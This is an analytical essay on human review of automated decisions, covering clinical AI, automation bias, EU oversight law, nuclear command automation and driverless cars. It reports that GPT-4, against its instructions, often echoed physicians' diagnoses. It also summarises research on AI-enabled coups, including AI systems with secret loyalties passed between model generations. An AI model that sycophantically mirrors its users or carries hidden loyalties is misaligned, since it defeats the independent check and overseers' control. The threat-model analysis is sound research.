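The students narrowly passed, while the physicians failed. The physicians avoided about a third of the AI's errors but got 67 questions wrong that the AI had answered correctly, mostly because they stuck to their own mistakes.

That complicates the argument that reviewers should be removed because they defer. Deference lowers both *c* and *f*. A reviewer who always defers leaves the error rate unchanged, so the only loss is the cost of employing them. Reviewers make a good machine worse when they defer too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a study by Pranav Rajpurkar's team of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was better than 78% of them on one measure of accuracy, but its help did not improve their average accuracy because they gave its output too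 little weight. An employer that trained such reviewers to be more sceptical could easily increase the number of errors.

### Failing on the same cases

A reviewer can correct only those of the machine's errors that they can recognise. If the two go wrong on the same cases, even a careful and independent reviewer will catch very little. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, therefore want hospitals to measure this overlap before they adopt a language model. Clinicians and the model would diagnose the same cases separately, and the hospital would count how often each was wrong. Their invented example has 1,000 cases:

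| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The model alone makes 75 errors and the clinician alone makes 95. A reviewer who always replaced the model's answer with their own would correct 60 errors but introduce 80 new ones, which is worse than using the model alone. A reviewer who always knew which answer to trust would leave only the 15 errors that both make. Most of the possible benefit of review therefore depends on how well people resolve disagreements with the model. Amoei and colleagues would send these disagreements to a second clinician who has not seen either answer.

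The overlap also limits *c*. Here the clinician would have got 60 of the model's 75 errors right, so review could correct at most 80% of them. If the model and the clinician were as accurate as before but shared 60 errors instead of 15, review could correct at most 20%. Even a reviewer who reached that limit would do more harm than good by spoiling more than 1.6% of the model's right answers, compared with 6.5% in the original example. The same reviewer can therefore improve one model's results much more than those of another equally accurate model.

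If the errors in the example were independent, the clinician and the model would both be wrong in about 0.7% of cases (9.5% of 7.5%). They are both wrong in 1.5%, roughly twice as many. Some excess overlap is likely, because difficult cases tend to be difficult for everyone. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 independently written versions of a program and found that they failed together much more often than expected by chance. Amoei and colleagues cite evidence that breast lesions that are hard for radiologists to diagnose are also hard for AI.

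Amoei and colleagues describe a 2025 comparison on 2,133 written cases in which physicians' errors differed more from AI models' errors than the models' errors did from one another. This is an argument for a hospital to keep its human reviewers rather than use a second AI model to check the first, even if the reviewers are less accurate than the second model would be.

These measurements take many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if the clinician and the model are both wrong more than 1.2 times as often as independence would predict. With 1,000 cases, however, a model whose errors were independent would have only a 3% chance of passing with enough certainty. With 20,000 cases, the chance would be 60%. Estimating *c* also takes many cases, and the more accurate the machine is, the longer it takes to find out whether its reviewers help, because they have fewer errors to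 catch. If a machine is wrong in 2% of cases, 1,000 cases contain about 20 errors. If a reviewer caught 8 of them, their true catch rate could be anywhere from 22% to 61%.

### Can reviewers do better?

If reviewers could catch more errors without overturning more correct answers, there would be less reason to remove them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial similar to the Pakistani one described earlier, tested a way to achieve this. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. The score was the average rating from three language models of different families. Physicians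 who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The improvement is encouraging, but the researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's answers, which may have made them unusually easy for the other models to detect. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, the other models may well fail to flag it. The study also compared physicians with and without the cues, so it doesn't show whether the physicians added anything to the traffic light. If three models can reliably spot bad advice, a hospital could simply block the advice that gets a red light.

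Warning reviewers about AI errors is easier than removing the reviewers. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 students to act as doctors and sort tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more numerous. The students could do this well without help. An AI advised them on 60 samples and was wrong about 10, all of which had 40% dark cells. Some students read beforehand that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, some that 80% were correct, and the rest got no figure.

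In the second half of the assisted task, students who had read that the AI was wrong on 20% of samples made fewer mistakes on those samples than students who were given no figure. Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising the risk of error works better than emphasising accuracy. Their results don't really support this, because the groups that received the two messages barely differed (p = 0.997). In a third experiment, a general warning gave some protection, but people who used the AI with the warning still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

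In the first experiment, students who had received no figure estimated afterwards that the AI was wrong 22% of the time. No other group came closer to the true figure of 17%. These students also made the most mistakes on the samples where the AI was wrong. They evidently noticed that the AI made errors, but this did not help them enough when they judged those samples.

Evidence is mixed on whether AI explanations help people. The 2024 meta-analysis found that they made no significant difference. In the 2026 one, people improved more with AI when it explained its answer, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of those experiments may be responsible. Bokov and colleagues cite a study in which explanations that contained errors still made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis. If explanations make people accept both right and wrong advice more readily, they lower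 both *f* and *c*. This would worsen automation bias, but could still reduce total errors when the machine is very accurate.

Employers can also change what they hold reviewers responsible for. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Skitka's group in which people made fewer errors of omission and commission when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Having to answer for a different part of the task did not help. Many workplaces instead make people answer for departing from the machine's advice. For example, American physicians who prescribe against the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk from addictive drugs, can attract attention as "overprescribers" and may put their licence at risk.

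### Who should answer first?

Amoei and colleagues want clinicians to record their own judgment in every case before they see the model's. This makes it harder for the model's answer to influence them. It also gives the hospital a record of how often reviewers correct the machine's errors and how often they replace its correct answers with wrong ones, which the test above requires.

Everett and colleagues compared physicians who answered before seeing GPT-4's analysis with physicians who saw it first. Overall scores did not differ significantly, but those who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. When the physicians who answered first then consulted GPT-4, their scores on those items rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

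One reason may be that GPT-4 was deferring to the physicians. The researchers had told it to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but in a sample of 58 cases it often did not. When it could see the physician's three initial diagnoses, it listed all three in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. A second opinion that repeats the first will catch few errors. A hospital could avoid this repetition by having the model analyse the case before anyone enters the physician's answer, then showing the physician and the model each other's answers.

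Physicians and AI may also do better when they don't work strictly one after the other. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies by Liu and colleagues, who found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other. Among the physicians who followed Everett's instructions properly, those who answered first also took about a minute and a half longer per case. An organisation that introduced the software to save time might not tolerate the delay for long.

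### Reviewing only some of the cases

Reviewers don't have to see every case. In Rajpurkar's study, AI helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, while low-confidence advice from the AI worsened radiologists' performance. Rajpurkar therefore proposes that AI read the X-rays it is confident about and radiologists read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure.

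The review test shows why this could work. Suppose the machine that is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases marks 100 cases as uncertain, and these include 11 of its 20 errors. A reviewer with the same skill as before, who sees only those 100, corrects about 4.4 errors and changes about 2.7 right answers to wrong ones. That leaves roughly 18 errors in total, compared with 41 if the reviewer checked all 1,000 cases. The reviewer now improves slightly on the machine alone while checking a tenth of the cases.

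The example may be optimistic in assuming that people are as reliable on uncertain cases as on easy ones. If the reviewer overturned 5% of the correct answers among the 100 uncertain cases instead of 3%, the benefit would disappear. The nine errors the machine made with high confidence would also take effect without review, so the arrangement depends on how accurately the machine estimates its own uncertainty.

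A hiring experiment supports giving advice selectively. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) asked people to make 25 decisions about imaginary applicants, with advice from one of several algorithms. Most algorithms that give advice recommend whatever looks best from the data, as if the recommendation would take effect automatically. The most successful one in the experiment was designed for people who follow advice only when they are uncertain. People using it made better decisions than both people without advice and the best algorithm working alone. The participants were not professional recruiters judging real applicants, but the result shows that people can improve on an algorithm's decisions if its designers plan for how people will respond to its advice.

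The meta-analyses weakly support the same conclusion. *AutoAnalysis* found that people and AI did better when they handled different parts of a task. In the 2024 meta-analysis, only three of the 106 experiments had divided the work in advance, and their average gain over the better of the person or the AI alone was not statistically significant. People and AI can divide a task without people checking the machine's output. A doctor might interview the patient while the software interprets the scan.

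The machine can also check the person's decisions. Professional tennis began doing this in 2006, when players gained the right to challenge an umpire's call and have a camera system called Hawk-Eye settle it. *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (Almog et al., 2024) found that umpires made fewer mistakes overall once Hawk-Eye could overrule them. They also became more inclined to call a ball in, so they made fewer wrong "out" calls but more wrong "in" ones. The researchers think umpires found it particularly embarrassing to have Hawk-Eye overturn an "out" call. An employer who uses a machine to review staff decisions should therefore expect staff to avoid the mistakes that would embarrass them most, which may not be the most harmful.

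### Does deference wrong the reviewer?

Jovchevski and colleagues think deference is a problem even apart from the errors it causes. They focus on strong automation bias, where a person defers to the machine despite having already seen the contrary evidence.

One example is a radiologist whose software classifies a lump in a patient's lung as benign. The radiologist notices that the lump has irregular edges and that the patient has smoked for years, and concludes that it probably isn't benign. But the radiologist sends the patient home without a follow-up because the software is supposed to be more accurate. On one common view, people act autonomously when their actions fit their own beliefs, and this radiologist's action does not.

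That argument works only if the radiologist is fairly sure. A radiologist who has doubts and knows that the software is usually right may reasonably trust it. Jovchevski and colleagues accept this, but add that people who keep abandoning correct judgments for wrong advice, and never trust the machine any less, may have stopped using their ability to revise their beliefs.

They also argue that staff who must write a long justification whenever they disagree with the software, but none when they agree, may gradually stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide. On this account, the employer has damaged their autonomy, even if each decision to defer was sensible.

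Finally, reviewers have a duty to the people affected. Organisations keep a human in high-stakes decisions partly so that somebody will consider the reasons in each case and answer for the result. A system's general reliability is a reason to trust it, but doesn't address the evidence about a particular patient. Jovchevski and colleagues conclude that an error caused by deferring on that basis is morally worse than the same error made by a machine openly given the decision.

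If a reviewer who defers is worse than no reviewer, an organisation that cannot stop its staff deferring should perhaps automate openly. Jovchevski and colleagues instead propose ways to make people think again. One is a "reflection machine", which prompts users to reflect critically on a decision. Another is a "defeater", a signal that the system's output may be unreliable in this case. The traffic light in the 2026 trial was much like a defeater.

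They also accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at a task people cannot check. Their argument is therefore strongest when the reviewer has evidence that the machine is wrong, such as the lump's irregular edges. It gives little reason to keep a reviewer who has only the same data as the machine and is worse at interpreting it. Many patients would presumably prefer the more accurate diagnosis, regardless of who is accountable for it.

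### What the law requires

European law often stops an organisation from removing the reviewer. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect them. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* points out that such rules distinguish between fully and partly automated decisions, even though many of the risks are similar. This gives an organisation a reason to keep somebody who merely approves the output. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the restriction this way, ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

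Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act classes many systems used in hiring, credit and public benefits as high-risk. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The system must also enable them to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias. Another article requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

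Under the Act the EU passed in 2024, these duties were to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, judging by the students who knew roughly how often their AI was wrong and followed it anyway. Vicente and Matute also point out that current legislation doesn't define adequate supervision or how to make sure that human intervention is meaningful. A company could train its reviewers and let them override the system without knowing whether they fix more errors than they introduce.

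The legal scholar Ben Green made a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and argued that they rely on people to oversee algorithms, which the evidence suggests people cannot do reliably. Green also argued that the promise of human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, and lets agencies and the companies that sell the systems blame the human overseer when something goes wrong.

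This is a reason not to rely on reviewers, but it doesn't support full automation. If an algorithm is acceptable only because somebody will catch its errors, and nobody can, removing the reviewer leaves the errors in place. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. In the terms used above, the agency would have to estimate *e*, *c* and *f* before it bought the system, which few of the organisations described so far seem to have done.

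Outside Europe, other rules and habits keep reviewers in place. epocrates notes that American medicine has no way to pay for care delivered without a clinician, and that its regulation and liability rules are designed for care that a clinician supervises. A hospital may keep a doctor who does not make diagnoses more accurate because it needs a clinician to bill for and someone who can be held liable. It may also want doctors who can still work when the software fails, a benefit that a case-by-case count of errors leaves out.

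## Why would a military or political leader want no operator who can refuse?

A leader who orders troops to fire on protesters may not want anyone to be able to object, whereas a hospital may want its doctors to object when the software is wrong. The leader may think the troops are honest, unbiased and good at their jobs and still fear that they will hesitate, refuse or join a coup, and making them more accurate would not ease this fear.

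A leader can automate either the execution of an order or the decision to give it. If execution is automated, the leader still decides, and machines do what soldiers would have done. This gives more control to a leader who fears disobedience. Automating the decision takes some control away, because the machine acts once certain conditions hold, even if the leader is dead or has had second thoughts.

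### Soldiers' refusal as a check on power

Most debate about autonomous weapons, which can attack without a person choosing each target, concerns wars between states. In a 2016 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Heather Roff considered what an authoritarian ruler could do with them at home. Roff started from a theory that leaders stay in power by keeping a "winning coalition" of supporters satisfied. A ruler who governs by force needs police, militias or mercenaries, who expect pay and status and may turn against the ruler if they don't get them. With autonomous weapons linked to surveillance and facial recognition, the ruler would not have to keep enforcers loyal with pay and status.

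Roff was writing about the cost of keeping enforcers loyal and did not directly discuss refusal of orders. But the argument easily extends to refusal, because a ruler who doesn't need soldiers' support doesn't need them to agree to shoot. Two objections are that rulers also depend on large bureaucracies, which machines would not replace, and that people eventually rise up against constant terror. Roff accepted that both might hold in some countries, but replied that no ruler has yet had a system of repression that didn't rely on people.

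A commenter on the post pointed out that a ruler could benefit well before that. Even if riot-control robots still needed remote operators, the operators could be fewer than riot police are now and could work unarmed in a few buildings. Digital records would show what each operator did, and a small number of armed loyalists could guard them all.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, put more weight on refusal itself. They note that soldiers often refuse to help with coups, and that officials sometimes refuse orders they consider unethical, as in the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the US attorney general resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. They worry that a head of state could replace such people with AI systems that are "singularly loyal" to one person.

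In one scenario, a country rushes to buy robot soldiers because a rival is arming. The head of state argues that the robots should obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which takes priority, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. The scenario is an illustration, not a forecast, and it assumes AI far more capable than any that existed when it was written.

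A robot could also be better than a soldier at refusing illegal orders. Davidson and colleagues want developers to build military AI that follows the law, and threats or the promise of promotion would not affect a system that did so reliably. They admit that lawful behavior is hard to specify. The president and the courts may disagree about what is legal, and a leader could give the system false information about the situation. Still, automation removes refusal only if the leader also controls the system's instructions.

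Soldiers' freedom to disobey doesn't always protect the public, since soldiers carry out coups as well as refusing to join them. An elected president with a disloyal army might have a good reason to want loyal machines that could stop a coup, but the same machines could also help the president seize power. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

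### Nuclear weapons and a small circle of officials

Johnson argues in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* that an authoritarian government that fears a coup or foreign interference may automate its nuclear forces so that only a few trusted officials need to be involved. Johnson gives China, North Korea and Pakistan as examples. In a shorter version for the Modern War Institute, Johnson notes that China keeps its warheads apart from its missiles and does not appear to have given junior commanders authority to launch. Automation could help such a government keep control centralised.

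Johnson expects democracies to be more reluctant, because their leaders answer to voters and have more settled relations with their armed forces.

This argument is about incentives, and there is little evidence yet that anyone has acted on them. When Johnson wrote in 2020, open sources contained no clear evidence that China used AI in its nuclear command system or planned to do so soon. Johnson gives a second motive for automation, the fear that a first strike would destroy a country's weapons before it could retaliate. North Korea could have both motives, so if it automated its forces, outsiders could not tell whether it had done so out of distrust of its officers.

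Fear of a coup is also a much better reason to automate carrying out an order than to automate the decision to give it. A ruler who won't trust a general with a nuclear weapon has little reason to let a computer start a war without orders.

In the Soviet Union, the general secretary almost certainly could not order a nuclear launch alone. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a procedure in which the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff would probably all have had to join a conference call before nuclear forces could launch.

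### What the Soviet "Dead Hand" did

The best-known attempt to automate nuclear retaliation is a Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which entered service in 1985. The Soviet leadership wanted to be sure of striking back even if an American attack killed them. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, interviewed Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who had helped to build it, and describes these steps:

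1. A high official switched the system on during a crisis. Until then it was mostly dormant.
2. The system monitored seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
3. If it detected one, it checked for a working communication link to the General Staff.
4. If the link worked and no more signs of attack appeared for a set time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shut down. Its designers assumed that in this case somebody was still alive to give the order.
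5. If the link was dead, the system passed the authority to launch to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. This might be a minister or a 25-year-old junior officer.
6. If that person chose to launch, special command missiles took off first and radioed launch orders to the nuclear missiles that had survived.

Dead Hand therefore did not launch by itself. Yarynich stressed that the people in the bunker "can" launch, and said that the high command had rejected several fully automatic designs. Podvig reports that officials in the 1980s discussed a fully automatic mode, which they would have switched on during a dangerous period and disclosed to the other side. The leadership did not support the idea, and the system never operated that way.

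An earlier account, Blair's *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), gives the people in the bunker less to do. It says a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and the rest was automatic. Podvig says no outsider knows how much freedom the operators had.

Missile crews elsewhere seem to have had no chance to refuse. Blair describes a test on 13 November 1984 in which a radio station near Moscow sent a launch order to a command missile at a test site. The command missile flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to a long-range missile there, which launched towards Kamchatka. In a war, whole missile fields could have launched this way without their crews taking part.

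So Dead Hand kept a person at the point of decision but removed many people from the execution. The direct link let orders reach the missiles even after an attack had destroyed everything in between. The evidence doesn't suggest that Soviet leaders removed people because they expected crews to disobey. Yarynich and another former official, Alexander Zheleznyakov, told Thompson that the system was also meant to restrain Soviet leaders, or in Zheleznyakov's words, "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists". If retaliation was certain, a leader who saw an ambiguous radar signal could switch on Dead Hand and wait instead of launching at once.

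The United States faced the same danger of losing its leaders but relied more on people. For decades it kept aircraft in the air with crews who could order a retaliatory strike, and Blair says it gave senior commanders authority to retaliate if they lost contact with Washington. That approach requires a government to trust more officers to launch when they should and at no other time.

### Stanislav Petrov's doubt

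On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States, and a few minutes later several more. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but the visual images showed no launch. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. A commission later concluded that the software had misinterpreted the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

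Petrov had several reasons to doubt the warning, none of which the computer could take into account. According to Podvig, he thought a surprise attack unlikely even at such a tense time, and he expected a real one to involve far more than a handful of missiles. He also knew that the system was new and had given false alarms before.

Petrov is often credited with preventing a nuclear war. Podvig believes the computer had already sent the warning to the General Staff, which received such alarms fairly regularly, though some accounts say Petrov kept it from his superiors. Nobody at the General Staff seems to have prepared to treat this alarm as real. If they had, the next step would probably have been a "preliminary command", which would have made a launch physically possible without ordering one.

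The leadership would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. In notes quoted in a post by the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019), Gennady Khromov, who worked on Soviet strategic programmes from the 1960s, wrote that an order to retaliate could come only after the first explosions. Leaders could technically have launched on a warning alone, and frightened people don't always follow procedure, so Petrov may still have reduced the danger. Podvig concludes that accounts of the incident are somewhat exaggerated.

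The case shows that a person can have good reasons to doubt a machine even when every technical check supports it, but not how often people would doubt it. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, thinks another officer might well have believed the computer.

Being right once is also weak evidence of good judgment when nearly all alarms are false. Suppose a real attack comes once in 1,000 years and a false alarm once a year. An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right about 99.9% of the time but would miss the only real attack.

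Petrov's job was to assess the alarm, and he did so correctly without refusing an order. An incident from the mid-1970s is closer to disobedience. A technical fault sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Podvig reports that only one obeyed, while the rest recognised the order as a mistake and ignored it.

The officers were right to ignore the mistaken order, but a leader could find the episode alarming because they may also ignore a real one. A leader who replaces them to prevent that loses protection against mistaken orders.

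### Threats that nobody can call off

A leader may also want to remove human choice to make a threat more believable. If one nuclear-armed country threatens another with a nuclear strike, the threatened country may reasonably expect the other to back down, because striking would invite the attacker's own destruction. The usual comparison is with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other knows that driver can no longer swerve and must do so themselves to avoid a crash.

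*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that an automated launch system works like throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken. A computer will launch whatever the consequences unless someone programs it to take them into account. The paper tests this idea in three preregistered survey experiments in Britain.

Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030, and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. Some read that Putin would make the final decision, while others read that an AI system would launch automatically if it detected a NATO attack. The second and third experiments used milder wording that did not specify whether Putin or the computer would make the final decision.

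| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (about 39% both times) |
| Support for using force anyway | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
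| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

The automated threat was somewhat more effective in the first experiment, where 20% of people strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9% for the threat under Putin's control. Even so, between 42% and 47% supported using force in both groups.

The politicians' answers do not fit the theory very well. They were more willing to back down from an automated threat, but not because they thought Russia was more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, or thought it would be easier to justify backing down to voters. Each politician read both versions, so some may have guessed what the researchers were comparing.

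The experiments measured what people believed about accidents, not how often automated systems would cause them. But the risk of war can rise even if the system works perfectly. Let *k* be the chance that NATO defies the threat, *n* the chance of a launch if it does, and *a* the chance of an accidental launch if it doesn't. The total risk is

*kn* + (1 − *k*)*a*.

If NATO would defy a human-controlled threat half the time, Putin would launch in 10% of those cases, and there are no accidents, the risk of nuclear use is 5%. If automation cuts NATO's defiance by nine points, to 41%, but the computer launches in 90% of those cases, the risk rises to about 37%, or 38% with a 2% chance of an accident. Automation would avoid increasing the risk only if the computer launched in no more than about 12% of cases of defiance, which would make it hardly more of a threat than Putin.

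Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on, but a real government would also struggle to prove that it had automated anything. It would be unlikely to share its code, and it could easily bluff. Johnson compares an automated system that the other side doesn't know about to tearing out the steering wheel without being able to throw it from the car. The Soviet Union kept Dead Hand secret even from its own chief arms negotiator.

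*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) suggests that a claim to have automated nuclear launch may be more convincing when it comes from an autocratic government known to distrust its military. The paper's experiments did not test this.

### Operators who stay but don't object

Keeping operators in place does not guarantee that anyone will object. Early in the Iraq War in 2003, US Army crews supervising the highly automated Patriot air defence system twice fired on friendly aircraft. According to the Modern War Institute article, Army investigators found that automation bias was a factor. Kania blames "naïve trust" in the system and poor preparation of its operators.

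These findings suggest that automation bias contributed to the incidents, but not that it was their only cause. Poor preparation matters too, because operators who don't know how a system tends to fail have little reason to question a particular result.

Petrov benefited from knowing that his warning system was unreliable. Podvig lists the poor reliability of Soviet warning systems among the things that made nuclear war less likely, because operators expected malfunctions. The attention research described earlier suggests that operators would check a more reliable system less. Johnson adds that officers may come to see an AI system as an authority, and people tend to obey authorities even when told to harm others.

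Thompson asked Yarynich whether anybody in the Dead Hand bunker would hold back from launching. By then, sensors would have indicated a nuclear attack, the line to Moscow would be dead, and the officer would be underground with a checklist. Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

A leader who fears disobedience might welcome operators who never object. But operators who don't question the system will carry out its mistakes as readily as a commander's orders. The Patriot crews carried out such mistakes when they shot down friendly aircraft, which no commander wanted.

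### Leaders have reasons to distrust machines too

Replacing officers with software means trusting the people who make it. Davidson and colleagues warn that an AI company's executives, or a foreign government, could build a secret loyalty into an AI system that then passes from one generation of systems to the next. A conspirator who wants to turn an army against its leader has to win over many soldiers, but one compromised system could be installed in thousands of identical robots. An autocrat who automates so that he has to trust fewer people may therefore give each of them more power to betray him.

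Another danger is that hackers might trigger a launch or stop a country from retaliating, and an intrusion could be harder to notice than a disloyal general. Schwartz and Horowitz add that leaders dislike giving up personal control, and they expect most leaders not to automate nuclear launch.

Michal Onderco and Madeline Zutt interviewed senior policymakers for the research behind Clingendael Spectator's *Will humans and/or machines save us from nuclear doomsday?* (2021). The policymakers clearly expected that people would always make launch decisions. Onderco and Zutt think this view puts too much faith in human judgment, since some leaders take large risks in a crisis. The interviews are also better evidence of what officials considered acceptable than of what a frightened leader would do.

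Automation tempts democratic leaders as well as autocrats. In *Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016), Michael Horowitz noted that discussion of military robots had focused on the United States because of its heavy use of drones, and warned that looking only at rich democracies could miss important trends.

Democracies have reasons to automate that don't depend on disloyal soldiers. Kania points out that people cannot react fast enough to defend against a large missile attack. Drones that can operate without a radio link are harder to jam. Some American analysts have proposed a US version of Dead Hand because faster missiles would leave a president less time to respond. A decision to automate is therefore weak evidence that leaders fear refusal, whether in a democracy or in an autocracy with the same military problems.

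### Official promises of human control

According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the United States, China, Britain and France have each made some public commitment to keep nuclear weapons under human control. Russia has not. Clingendael Spectator reports that Russia said in 2011 it had reactivated its Perimeter system, but insists that a person is always in control of it. The United States and China have also informally agreed not to automate nuclear decisions. Schwartz and Horowitz want a legally binding agreement among more nuclear powers, but accept that compliance might be impossible to check.

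Promises of human control also don't specify which humans have it. A president could claim to have kept nuclear weapons under human control even if the president alone decided to launch and machines carried out every later step, leaving no officer who could refuse.

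## What happens to safety once the professionals are gone?

Driverless taxis are probably the best case for removing people. In September 2026 the American company Waymo reported that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have been (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). The company put the reduction at 82% (quoted in Slashdot, 2026, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*). Together the two figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes, compared with the 1,026 or so that human drivers would have had.

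Waymo did this analysis itself, but outsiders have found something similar. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Professional taxi drivers might crash less often than the average driver, since ordinary motorists include teenagers and drunks, but the gap is large enough that Waymo would probably still crash less often than the professionals.

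The comparison leaves out freeways, because Waymo's safety page uses human crash rates for surface streets. Deaths are also too rare to support firm conclusions. American drivers kill a little over one person per 100 million miles, so human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 271 million miles.

Waymo's most serious trouble this year came on freeways. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways after cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones and one had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. The department called this "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo says nobody was hurt. It then stopped freeway rides everywhere, including outside California. It had offered them in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto,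 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

### One flaw in every car

When a human driver misreads a row of cones, other drivers usually don't make the same mistake. But Waymo's cars share their software, so if one misreads a closed lane, the others will probably misread a similar one. This is shared failure, in which a single flaw affects every copy of a system.

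Two equally accurate systems can have very different worst days if the errors in one tend to happen together. Suppose that 1,000 human drivers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious error on any day, independently of one another. Suppose also that a fleet of 1,000 identical self-driving cars has a flaw that appears on one day in 1,000 and causes every car to make the error that day.

| | Human drivers | Identical cars |
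|---|---|---|
| Average errors per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with at least one error, in ten years | about 2,300 | 3 or 4 |
| Errors on the worst day in ten years | about 6 | 1,000 |

Real systems fall between these extremes. If *n* drivers each make an error with probability *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two drivers' errors, the variance of the daily total is

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

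With 1,000 drivers, a correlation of 0.01 between their errors makes the variance of the total number of errors about 11 times as large, while the average stays the same. Human errors are somewhat correlated too, because snow and public holidays affect many drivers at once.

Shared failure also makes a good safety record less informative. In the example, the identical cars have a 69% chance of going a year without an error, while the human drivers would make about 365. A regulator who ran a one-year trial would probably conclude that the cars were perfect.

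On the other hand, a company can correct a flaw shared by all its driverless cars with one software update, or withdraw the cars until it has done so. Nobody can do that with all the human drivers who are careless near roadworks. Withdrawing cars is fairly easy for a taxi company because passengers can take another taxi, but a hospital that switches off its diagnostic software needs doctors who can diagnose patients without it.

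### Errors that nobody sees

A professional who decides a case may notice things nobody asked about. Sánchez describes a trial of a system that checks people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist reviewing its results. Among 900 people, it detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. A specialist examining the same eyes might also notice signs of glaucoma, which would go unrecorded if the system checks only for diabetic damage.

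The gap in the records can then affect later systems, because developers train new models on past records. If only the specialists wrote down a certain kind of fact, records made after they leave won't include it, and nobody can test whether it would have improved the predictions.

Independent decisions also help an organisation estimate how much its machine misses. Suppose a machine and a radiologist read the same mammograms without seeing each other's answers. The machine finds 60 cancers and the radiologist finds 50, of which 40 are the same. The machine therefore found 80% of the radiologist's cancers. If it found 80% of all the cancers, there were 75 in total and it missed 15. In general, if the two find *a* and *b* cancers and *m* of them are the same, the estimated total is

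*ab*/*m*.

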